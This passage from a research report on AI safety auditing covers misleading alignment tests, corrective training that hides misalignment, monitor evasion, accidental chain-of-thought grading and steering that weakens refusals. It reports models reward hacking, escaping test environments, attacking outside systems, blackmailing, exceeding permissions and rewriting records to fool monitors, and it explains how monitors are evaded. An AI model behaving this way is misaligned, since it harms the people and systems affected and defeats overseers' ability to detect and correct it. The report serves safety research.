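Later tests found larger differences between Mythos 5 and other models. In 150 simulated runs of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also scored models from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) on biased reasoning, in which a model argues away evidence or rules that get in the way of its task. Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and Mythos Preview about 2.4. When Anthropic resumed from a midpoint in Mythos 5's training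 and used more exercises meant to restrain the model, the resulting version averaged about 2.8.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the gap the original tests missed. Anthropic built the reasoning test from scenarios that had brought out the fault in Mythos 5 and other models. In the hacking runs, the auditor actively tried to provoke misconduct, and whenever Mythos 5 did serious harm, it had written, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake. The retrained model also differed from the version Anthropic had passed over, and nobody knows whether that version would have attacked PyPI.

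Still, the original tests probably understated the harm of leaving the exercises out. If they had shown a large difference, Anthropic would presumably have kept the exercises. It is less clear what the company would have done with no alignment tests. It might have kept the exercises as a precaution, in which case the tests made matters worse, or it might have followed its employees' preference and chosen the same version anyway, in which case the tests made no difference.

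### A deliberately flawed model that passed an audit

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that shows more directly how wrong an audit can be. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments from its real training work, each made up of a task and the program that scores it. Models had exploited or could exploit all 80 by reward hacking, which means earning a training reward without doing the assigned task, for example by taking advantage of a fault in the scoring program.

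The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, even when that meant doing harm. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models behaved far less badly in the same hacking simulations.

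Anthropic's general automated audit reportedly missed the change. The model's overall alignment score, where lower is better, went from 4.34 before the extra training to 4.20 after it. The slight improvement may be chance, but a useful audit should have shown the score getting much worse. The audit probably missed the fault because it appears mainly when the model has a score to gain, and many audit conversations offer none.

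The same kind of auditing software did find the fault once researchers gave it a suitable scenario. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found that the flawed model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. The general audit was therefore weak at least partly because of the situations it tested. But the researchers knew what to look for, because they had created the fault and could copy the Hugging Face incident.

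This experiment avoids some of the difficulty of finding test cases, because the fault came from tasks used in actual training and nobody had to script the bad behaviour. The researchers selected only flawed tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often such models arise by accident. The audit also didn't mislead Anthropic into releasing the model, because the company knew what it had built.

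### Bad results that stopped work

Inspection tools have also made companies more cautious. In February 2026, while monitoring Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic found that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, corrected the tasks involved and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

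By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than its staff could check the ones its tools flagged. It had also accidentally graded some chains of thought during training. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and repaired those before reinstating them.

The summer pauses, by contrast, followed break-ins that Anthropic's audits had failed to predict. The company suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own tests too. It also stopped training on higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some of those environments were still suspended at the end of August. These pauses show that the company would slow down after bad news. The February rollback and the April freeze are better evidence that the tools help, since the flawed training would probably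 have continued without monitoring.

Some evidence also suggests that audits can catch a bad model before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic openly and gave them, along with two harmless ones, to a person working with an automated auditing agent. The pair identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the harmless ones. However, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and the sabotaging models had not been trained in concealment. The result suggests that an audit would detect open sabotage of the company, which is much easier than detecting the faults in Mythos 5.

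### How often a good result led to more risk

These accounts document misleading results well, but they contain little evidence that those results led to riskier deployment. Only OpenAI says it released a faulty model because of a good result. That is still a company's explanation of its own mistake, which may overstate the test's influence and understate that of schedule or habit. Anthropic's choice of Mythos 5 would be a second case if the company would otherwise have kept the restraining exercises. Even without the reassuring results, Anthropic might well have released Sonnet 4.5 and given Mythos Preview first to staff and then to selected partners.

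The cases cannot show how common the problem is. Misleading results are usually discovered only after something goes wrong, so the worst cases may still be unknown. But companies also seldom write about releases where a check correctly found no problems. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, possibly more because it publishes a lot than because it errs often. In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an AI evaluation organisation, independently investigate the break-ins with wide access to transcripts and staff.

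In both cases where a good result may have led to a riskier choice, the company also had a warning and discounted it. OpenAI favored better numbers over its testers' unease, and Anthropic treated a small drop in alignment scores as noise. Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct flags about the training environments as false alarms. A more sensitive test would have helped in such cases only if the people deciding had also been more willing to act on its results.

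## Can corrective training hide a bad disposition instead of removing it?

A general audit missed the fault in Anthropic's deliberately flawed model because the fault appeared mainly when the model had a score to gain. Corrective training can leave a model with a similarly hidden fault. After training on examples of good behaviour, the model passes the usual tests but still behaves badly in situations that neither the training nor the tests covered. Researchers have found this with three common corrective methods. These methods generally improved the models' behaviour overall, so the main danger is trusting the test results too much. Training a model on an inspection tool's verdicts is riskier, because it can also make the tool unreliable.

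### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user it was insecure. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread of misbehavior from a narrow task to unrelated ones *emergent misalignment*. One explanation is that such training teaches the model to play a malicious character, which it then also plays in other conversations.

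In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three methods that earlier studies had recommended for countering this effect. They asked each model eight open questions 100 times each, including how to make a quick buck, and had another language model judge the answers. Then they asked again with a cue that resembled the training examples. *Conditional misalignment* is misaligned behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains such cues.

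Their explanation is that fine-tuning rewards a model for fitting the examples of insecure code, which it can do by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse whenever a prompt looks like those examples. GPT-4o appears to do both. After training on insecure code alone, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt suggested coding. The corrective methods remove most of the general tendency but leave some of the tendency tied to cues in the prompt.

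### Adding good examples to the bad ones

The simplest method is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on generated recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes. Every fish recipe contained a poison, and the rest were harmless. When asked what to do when bored on a road trip, the model never gave a misaligned answer. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. It also gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, but never when the question didn't specify an industry. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall.

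A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, though the questions still had nothing to do with code.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with the coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
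| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Making a tenth of the training examples good was enough to make GPT-4o look almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions. With the cue, some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the examples were insecure code. On some questions, models trained on more insecure code gave fewer misaligned answers than models trained on less, so a developer that tests only a few questions could easily misjudge the overall trend.

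This kind of mixing also happens by accident. Companies assemble training material from many teams and suppliers, and some of it is flawed, as Anthropic found when it checked its training environments. The good material around a flawed environment may then keep that environment's effects from showing up in the standard tests, as the helpful conversations did here.

### Training on good examples afterwards

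A developer that has already trained a model on bad examples can then train it on good ones. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. After all 10,000, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding cue, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%.

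This is the weakest of their results. Three models answered eight questions 100 times each, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. The remaining misalignment is probably real, because it was concentrated in two of the eight questions and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. But a developer that cut the rate from 65% to under 0.5%, even on the prompts most likely to cause trouble, would reasonably be pleased with the training.

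A more realistic experiment, from 2025 work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Dubiński and colleagues discuss, had a more worrying result. It began with models that had learned to exploit faulty scoring during reward-based training and had become more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced their misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when they carried out tasks as agents. Agentic work is an ordinary use of these models, so finding the remaining misalignment didn't require an unusual cue.

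Researchers had seen something similar in models they had sabotaged on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The behaviour could survive further training on good examples, reward-based training, and training on inputs chosen to make the model fail. A deliberately planted behaviour may be weak evidence about other faults. But the researchers in the 2026 experiments supplied bad examples without planting a trigger, and the link between the cue and the misbehaviour still formed during training.

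### Making the bad behaviour seem requested

The third method, inoculation prompting, keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour or permits it. The developer removes the instruction before use. If the training prompt is "You are a malicious, evil assistant", writing insecure code follows the instruction, so the model can fit the examples without becoming malicious in general. The risk is that the model becomes malicious when instructed, and that a much wider range of instructions triggers this than the developer intended.

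Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with that prompt. The resulting models behaved well on the standard questions, but under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" they gave misaligned answers up to 31% of the time, depending on the instruction. These instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to inoculate GPT-4.1 against a hidden persona. The training set contained 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography among 3,000 harmless examples. The questions for those 90 answers all included an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, models given that instruction said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in nine of ten models. But when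 the researchers restored the prompt, those nine claimed to be Hitler almost every time. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought out the persona fairly often.

The treatment therefore greatly improved behaviour in the usual case but made the worst case much worse. It is unclear how far this generalises. A loosely related prompt set off some of the models 90% of the time and others never, although only the random element in their training differed. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked far better, and the persona then returned only under prompts very close to that one.

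In one data set that had been considered a safe control, users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment in models trained on it, and took this as evidence that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. But GPT-4.1 models trained on the same data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when given a cue about preparing class materials, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

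A developer at least knows its own inoculation prompt, which may help it search for others that have the same effect. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen on bad medical, financial, legal, security and sporting advice. With no instruction, the smaller inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time. With the malicious-assistant prompt they did so 48.1% of the time, though some of that may be plain obedience to a request for malice. The team then scored each test prompt t by how closely it put the model in the state it had been in during training:

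a(t) = the average, over questions q, of cos(h(q,t), μ).

Here h(q,t) is the list of activations just before the model begins its answer, and μ is the average of that list over the inoculated training examples. The cosine between h(q,t) and μ is 1 when they point in the same direction.

This score correlated with how much misalignment each prompt provoked, at 0.89 in the smaller models and 0.77 in the larger ones. For similarity of wording and meaning, as measured by a separate text model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. The result is only a correlation from one family of models, but it suggests that developers could use inspection tools to check the work of shaping tools. They could screen thousands of candidate prompts by their activations and test the closest ones.

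Newer forms of inoculation have the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) built its prompts around an invented word that ordinary users would never type. Every cue containing the word raised misalignment. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with English synonyms often raised it too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

These findings matter in practice because Anthropic uses inoculation in training Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in their realistic set-up. It probably helped that the model learned from its own outputs instead of another model's and that it wrote out its reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using examples it had written itself, 11.6% of its answers to the original inoculation prompt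 were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. Including reasoning in the examples lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. Neither change reliably eliminated the problem, and the team did not test reward-based training, which Anthropic uses.

Inoculation can also interfere with the tools used to monitor training. When Anthropic tested the monitor it used while training Claude Mythos Preview, the monitor failed to flag one known way of cheating because an inoculation prompt had described it as permitted.

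### Is the corrected model safer?

In most of these experiments the answer is yes. Dubiński and colleagues say themselves that the methods may still be beneficial, because they often eliminate misalignment without cues and also reduce it when cues are present, provided developers know their limits. If a share c of all requests contains a cue, the overall rate of misaligned answers is

M = c × (rate with the cue) + (1 − c) × (rate without it).

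Suppose that 5% of requests contain a coding cue. A GPT-4o model trained only on insecure code would misbehave on 65% of requests with the cue and 20% of those without it, or about 22% overall. If insecure code made up only a fifth of the training data, the rates would be 22.3% with the cue and at most 0.4% without it, or at most about 1.5% overall. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments with different prompts, but no plausible adjustment would change which model misbehaves more often overall.

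If a developer was going to release the model anyway, diluting the data greatly benefits the public, because it cuts the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions from a fifth to 1.5%. But most developers would notice a rate of a fifth and not release the model. The diluted model passes the usual tests, so the same developers may release it. The public is then worse off, even though the model is better, because it faces a rate of 1.5% instead of none.

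Anthropic argues that misalignment tied to particular contexts is less dangerous than the overall rate might suggest. It sees no reason to expect such behaviour to be strategic, secret or consistent across contexts, so it doubts that models as capable as Mythos Preview would cause serious damage this way. Its main concern is that a cue that triggers the behaviour could coincide with an opportunity to do harm, which it considers rare. That view may be too optimistic for coding, because programming tasks are a common source of flawed training examples and are also where companies give models the most access to their computers.

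Broader testing is of limited help because a developer that does not know which training examples were bad is unlikely to guess the cues that accompany them. Catching the examples before or during training looks more promising. Anthropic ran a key part of its training monitor on several data sets from research on emergent misalignment, and it reliably detected all of them. It also detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to have raised a serious alarm.

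### Training on a monitor's verdicts

A developer could also use a monitor that catches so much in training, by lowering the reward whenever it flagged something. The model would learn to avoid flags, but as with any test used in training, it may do so without giving up the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch.

Suppose a model cheats on 20% of its tasks and a monitor catches 90% of the cheating, so 2% of tasks involve unnoticed cheating. After training on the monitor's verdicts, the model cheats on 10% of tasks, but the monitor catches only 5% of that cheating. The model cheats half as often, yet the share of tasks with unnoticed cheating has risen from 2% to 9.5%. If the developer blocks whatever the monitor flags, almost five times as much cheating now gets through. The training helps only if the developer ignores the flags, since all the cheating would then get through either way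 and there is now half as much of it.

OpenAI found this kind of pattern when it penalised a model for reasoning that a monitor had flagged. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. The monitor could read only the chain of thought, so one that also saw the model's actions might have caught more. However, OpenAI had found earlier that a monitor with access to the reasoning did far better than one limited to actions, and the penalty removed that advantage. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting such strong pressure on the chain of thought and use a separate model to tidy up any reasoning they want to show to customers.

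A model can evade a monitor more easily when it gets many attempts and feedback. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of cheating so that the training monitor would be less likely to detect the cheating. With a single attempt, every rewritten record still scored high enough to raise a serious alarm. With up to 50 attempts, and a view of the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% scored below that level. Anthropic regards the second test as unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor. But reward-based training is also a long series of attempts with feedback, which is why a monitor that works well on an ordinary model can fail on one that has trained against it.

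Finding a fault is of little use if nobody corrects it. Anthropic tries to correct faults without developing or training the correction against the monitors and audits that found them, so that it can use these later to check whether the correction worked. Its staff build a separate fixed test that reproduces the problem, develop the correction against that test, and train on a third set of examples that resembles neither the test nor the original findings. After early versions of Mythos Preview exceeded their permissions during internal use, the company added training environments that penalised such conduct, and deliberately made them unlike both its tests and the situations where the incidents had occurred. It also rewarded the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for succeeding at the task, so hiding the behaviour better would bring no extra reward.

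Studying the causes of a behaviour before correcting it is slow. Anthropic took several months to correct blackmail, which some Claude models had attempted in simulated office scenarios. It has not yet tried to correct other behaviours, including models reporting suspected wrongdoing to outsiders, because it has not studied their causes well enough.

### Chains of thought graded by accident

Companies that had decided not to train on the chain of thought have trained on it by mistake. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had given the programs that assign rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reward-based training episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

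Anthropic does not know how much this error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on their ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. One test measured whether models could carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. Mythos Preview was also much more capable in general, so the error may not have contributed to the increase.

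The safety research organisation Redwood Research was less concerned about these particular models than about how Anthropic had let this happen. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which Redwood published, counts at least two independent technical errors (CoT means chain of thought). An earlier error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have been clear about whether it wanted to avoid training against the CoT at all.

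Redwood's post suggests that someone reading 100 random samples of what the reward programs received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance that 100 of them include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood estimated that a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of weeks of one person's work. It also acknowledged that Anthropic's case for the safety of Mythos Preview did not rely much on the chain of thought, and that Anthropic therefore had not made protecting the chain of thought a top priority.

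The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors and found some in its earlier training runs. It gave Redwood Research a draft of its findings, and Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the evidence. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders that could see the chain of thought scored 1.5% of the trajectories (records of single attempts at a task).

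OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done substantial damage, for two reasons. Seeing the reasoning did not change the graders' scores in any easily measurable way. The models' monitorability, which OpenAI had begun to measure systematically in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. For a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the error and got about the same monitorability score.

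Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about rare but important remarks. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one of every 1,000 affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only then, those cases would make up about 1.5 in every 100,000 trajectories, too few to show in the average score or in a general measure of monitorability. The model might still learn to leave such remarks out. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed remarks like these.

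Such a small share could matter because leading models go through so much training. OpenAI had run experiments in which grading the chain of thought did not noticeably change properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of those experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. But a habit of mentioning bad intentions may be easier to train away than the properties OpenAI tested.

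Even then, the chain of thought would keep much of its value. Redwood Research expects that a model trained this way would still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, because it would need the reasoning to do the work. But the developer would lose the stray remarks that would have revealed a bad disposition before any harm was done.

Other effects of training may threaten the chain of thought more than accidents of this kind. New models learn partly from the outputs of older ones and may learn to leave out the same things. Training a model's answers can also change its written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because Claude does not distinguish sharply between reasoning and answers, so training on one also shapes the other.

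### The dispute over training on a model's internals

If the chain of thought is becoming less reliable, developers will depend more on probes and other tools that examine activations. In 2026 researchers argued over whether anyone should use those tools in training. The dispute centred on Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* notes that a model learns many things at once from any example. A text that solves a sum in the style of a pirate makes the model better at arithmetic and more likely to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses sparse autoencoders to split the change each example would make to the model into labelled parts, so that the developer can keep the arithmetic and leave out the pirate talk. Applied to insecure code, this would mean learning the programming without the malice, which the three corrective methods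 do not fully achieve.

Critics reply with Amodei's argument that interpretability should serve as a test that models are not trained to pass. If a developer trains against bad behaviour and it disappears, the developer can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations. If it has trained against the activations too, it has no deeper level left to check. Critics also worry that companies may adopt a technique that seems to stop cheating, because it is commercially attractive, unless someone shows that it damages their inspection tools. They argue that companies should first have to show that it does not.

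Goodfire concedes that a model carelessly trained to satisfy a probe will learn to fool it, and that if the developer simply blocks the change associated with an unwanted concept, the model will find another way to represent the concept. Goodfire therefore avoids working directly against what the training examples teach. To reduce false statements, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the result only as a reward. The company reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model.

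That is encouraging evidence about one kind of fault. A model that makes up facts is usually not hiding a plan, so the result may not carry over to deception. The probe may also still catch the old kinds of false statements while missing new kinds that the model now produces.

Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. This division would be practical because training tools have to run constantly with little compute, while testing before release can be slow and thorough. But the company admits that the most successful tools rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the testing tools can be. If training pushes a model's bad dispositions into a form that one such tool misses, the others may well miss it too. Goodfire describes all its solutions to this problem as hypothetical.

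Other researchers defend the work without being sure that developers should ever use it on leading models. They point out that all training pushes a model towards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and they see no obvious principle that permits this for a model's answers but never for its activations. Interpretability also includes many techniques, and breaking one need not break the rest. Some goals, such as having a model do the right thing for the right reason, may be much easier to specify with access to its internals. It is also not yet clear that the tools are good enough to serve as a final check on a model. If they aren't, strictly protecting them would preserve little of value.

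Both sides accept that a tool can become less reliable with use, and they disagree mostly about which uses degrade it and how fast. Some distinctions seem sensible even before the experiments are done. Training a model against a fixed probe may leave the information where a new probe can find it, whereas retraining the probe every few hundred steps keeps pushing the model to change until no simple probe works. Using a model's internals to change its coding style is less likely to damage a lie detector than using them to penalise signs of deception. Experiments on small models can answer such questions without putting anyone at risk, so the case for the research is strong. The case for using these tools to train a model for release depends on having at least one good test that the training has not affected, and no developer has yet demonstrated one.

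### Suppressed expressions of emotion

Training can also change what a model writes about itself, which bears on whether the model's welfare deserves concern. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They used the model's activations on these stories to derive a direction for each emotion, which they could measure or use to steer the model.

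These directions affected what the model did. The researchers gave it seven programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. As they moved from suppressing the "desperate" direction to amplifying it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example with "desperate" amplified, the model reasoned calmly, with no sign of desperation in the text, to a solution that would pass the tests without doing the job. Suppressing the "calm" direction also increased cheating, but there the text was full of capital letters and outbursts. An internal state can evidently drive a model's behaviour whether or not it shows in the text.

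Sofroniew and colleagues warn against training models to stop expressing negative emotions. Such training might teach a model to conceal an internal representation without changing it, and the concealment might spread to other matters, much as the effects of training on insecure code spread to other subjects. They did not test this, but their measurements suggest that ordinary training can change a model's internal representations as well as its output. After Anthropic's later training, the directions for brooding and gloomy states were more active than in the original model, those for exuberance and spite were less active, and the tone of the answers had shifted in a similar way. But that training was not meant to suppress a particular emotion, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if developers tried to.

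None of this shows that a model feels anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, says this explicitly, and says it is better for models to express such states openly than to learn to mask them. Anyone who takes seriously the possibility that models feel needs evidence, and the easiest to obtain is what a model writes about its condition. That evidence is weak because training shapes it. If a developer has penalised complaints, their absence is no evidence at all that the model is well. A welfare assessment that counted it as a good sign would be falsely reassuring, and the model, if anyone, would be harmed. Training a model to talk about its feelings would create the opposite error, because its reports could then suggest feelings it doesn't have.

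Measurements of activations could provide a further check, as long as developers keep them out of training, for the same reason that they should keep a lie detector out of it. These measurements would not be conclusive either, because the directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found respond in the same way to the emotions of a user or a character in a story. A strong reading for despair may mean only that the model is writing about someone in despair.

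## Does steering a model in one respect make it less safe in others?

Steering a small open model in one respect often makes it less safe in others. Corrective training can leave a bad disposition in place but hidden. Activation steering can also weaken good dispositions. In several 2026 studies, steering language models towards goals unrelated to safety made them more willing to help with harmful requests. Developers can find and reduce much of this damage, but only if they also test behaviours they didn't set out to change.

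### How steering works

A developer picks a layer of the model and adds the same list of numbers to its activations each time the model processes a word:

new activation = old activation + α × v.

Here v is the steering vector for some trait and α sets its strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. The vector is the average difference in activations between paired texts:

v = average over pairs of (h₊ − h₋),

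where h₊ is the activation on the text with the trait and h₋ the activation on the text without it.

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two steering vectors, neither of which came from harmful material. The first was meant to make models answer in JSON, a strict format that other software can read. The researchers recorded activations on ordinary requests, with and without an added instruction to use JSON, and averaged the difference. They computed the second vector, for compliance, from 100 harmless instructions by contrasting the start of a refusal with the start of a helpful answer.

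### Harmless goals, weaker refusals

Both vectors did what the team wanted in all three models:

| Model | Valid JSON, before and after JSON steering | Harmless requests refused, before and after compliance steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61% → 74% | 9% → 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63% → 69% | 2% → 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 69% → 81% | 18% → 1% |

The team then gave the models 400 harmful requests. Compliance steering raised the share that Llama-3-8B answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5%. This is not very surprising, since the vector pushes against refusing in general. JSON steering raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, which is more surprising because an output format has nothing to do with safety. Steering also made existing attacks more effective. One automated attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 77% to 89% with JSON steering and to 95% with compliance steering.

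In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, then tested them on 100 harmful requests. In the most striking case, steering a 14-billion-weight Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with these requests from 4% to 42%.

That case is far from typical. Across all traits and strengths, steering changed the same model's compliance with plainly worded harmful requests by 3.3 percentage points on average, and the averages for the six models ranged from 1.5 to 4.2. Some changes were improvements. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models refuse more harmful requests, though it also made them refuse more harmless ones.

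In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026), two of the same researchers, later steered this Qwen model towards three traits, including self-awareness. They report that compliance with plain harmful requests rose by an average of only 1.4 points at normal steering strength and 5.2 at the highest. It rose much more with adversarial prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safeguards. Across seven test conditions, six of them adversarial, average harmful compliance rose from 9% to 26.8%.

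### Why refusals weaken

The proposed cause is that the steering vector overlaps with whatever the model uses to recognise harmful requests. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends heavily on a single direction in a model's activations, which researchers can estimate by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Adding a steering vector that points partly the opposite way moves the model's activations on a harmful request closer to those on harmless requests.

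Suppose, as a simplification, that a model gives each request a harmfulness score w·h and refuses when the score is above 10. Steering changes every score by α(w·v). If that change is −3, a request that scored 12 drops to 9 and gets an answer, but the model still refuses one that drops from 20 to 17. Adversarial wording might lower a blatantly harmful request's score from 20 to 12 before steering. The original model would still refuse it, but the steered model would answer. This would explain why steering can do little harm on plain requests and a lot on adversarial ones.

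Xiong and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. Before steering, a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations. After steering with either vector, about 60% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side of the classifier's boundary. However, they drew that boundary on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and such maps can distort distances. They also found that steering changed the model's word probabilities most at the start of an answer, where the first few words usually determine whether the model refuses or helps.

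In the audit by Li and colleagues, a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction strongly predicted its effect on harmful compliance in five of the six models, explaining at least 85% of the variation between vectors under one type of adversarial prompt. In the smallest model, it explained almost none. But when the researchers removed the overlapping part of each vector, its effect on compliance shrank by only about 15–25% in the larger models. The overlap is therefore one cause, but most of the effect must come from something else.

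Li and Kasneci looked for the rest by having an optimisation procedure find the harmful part of each vector. It searched for a direction r, of length one, and removed the vector's component along it:

v* = v − (r·v)r.

The procedure chose r to restore refusals of harmful requests, on condition that the intended effect stayed about the same and that the model did not refuse more harmless requests. These are the average rates of harmful compliance over the seven conditions:

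| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, refusal direction removed | Steered, learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept 88% of the intended effect in Qwen 14B and slightly increased it in the other two models. They also held up against three kinds of attack not used in training. Most of the damage was therefore avoidable. But the conditions were essential, because dropping both in one test on Llama raised refusals of harmless requests by 50 points. The method also repairs only the side effect a developer thinks to measure, which in this study was weaker refusal.

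### What the developer sees

A developer that steers a model towards JSON will naturally count how many outputs are valid. With Llama-2-7B, it would see a 13-point improvement but miss an increase in harmful answers. That increase would also be hard to notice in ordinary use. Suppose every request needs JSON and one in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, steering would produce about 13,000 more valid outputs and 11 or 12 more harmful answers. Someone who read 1,000 answers at random would have about an 11% chance of seeing any of the extra harmful ones.

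Checking that a steered model still refuses harmful requests helps, but it may not be enough. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) applied five steering methods to models with up to 8 billion weights. They wanted the models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steered models refused fewer of these requests, stayed fluent, kept their general knowledge and mathematical ability, and mostly still refused harmful requests that were stated plainly. A careful developer might well have released them on these results. But all five methods made the models substantially more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, even when the researchers had designed the steering to preserve refusals.

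Goyal and Daumé III found the same problem outside refusals. They also steered models to rely on a document supplied with a question when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steering worked, and the models could still answer from memory when they had no document, but they became easier to mislead with irrelevant or false documents.

Few researchers had checked whether steering a model in one respect makes it less safe in others. Goyal and Daumé III reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found that only two had evaluated behaviour closely related to the target, and none had tested whether that behaviour held up under adversarial conditions. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests on the steered model before release, and again whenever the developer changes the steering vector, its strength or the layer where it is applied.

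### Vectors taken from a badly trained model

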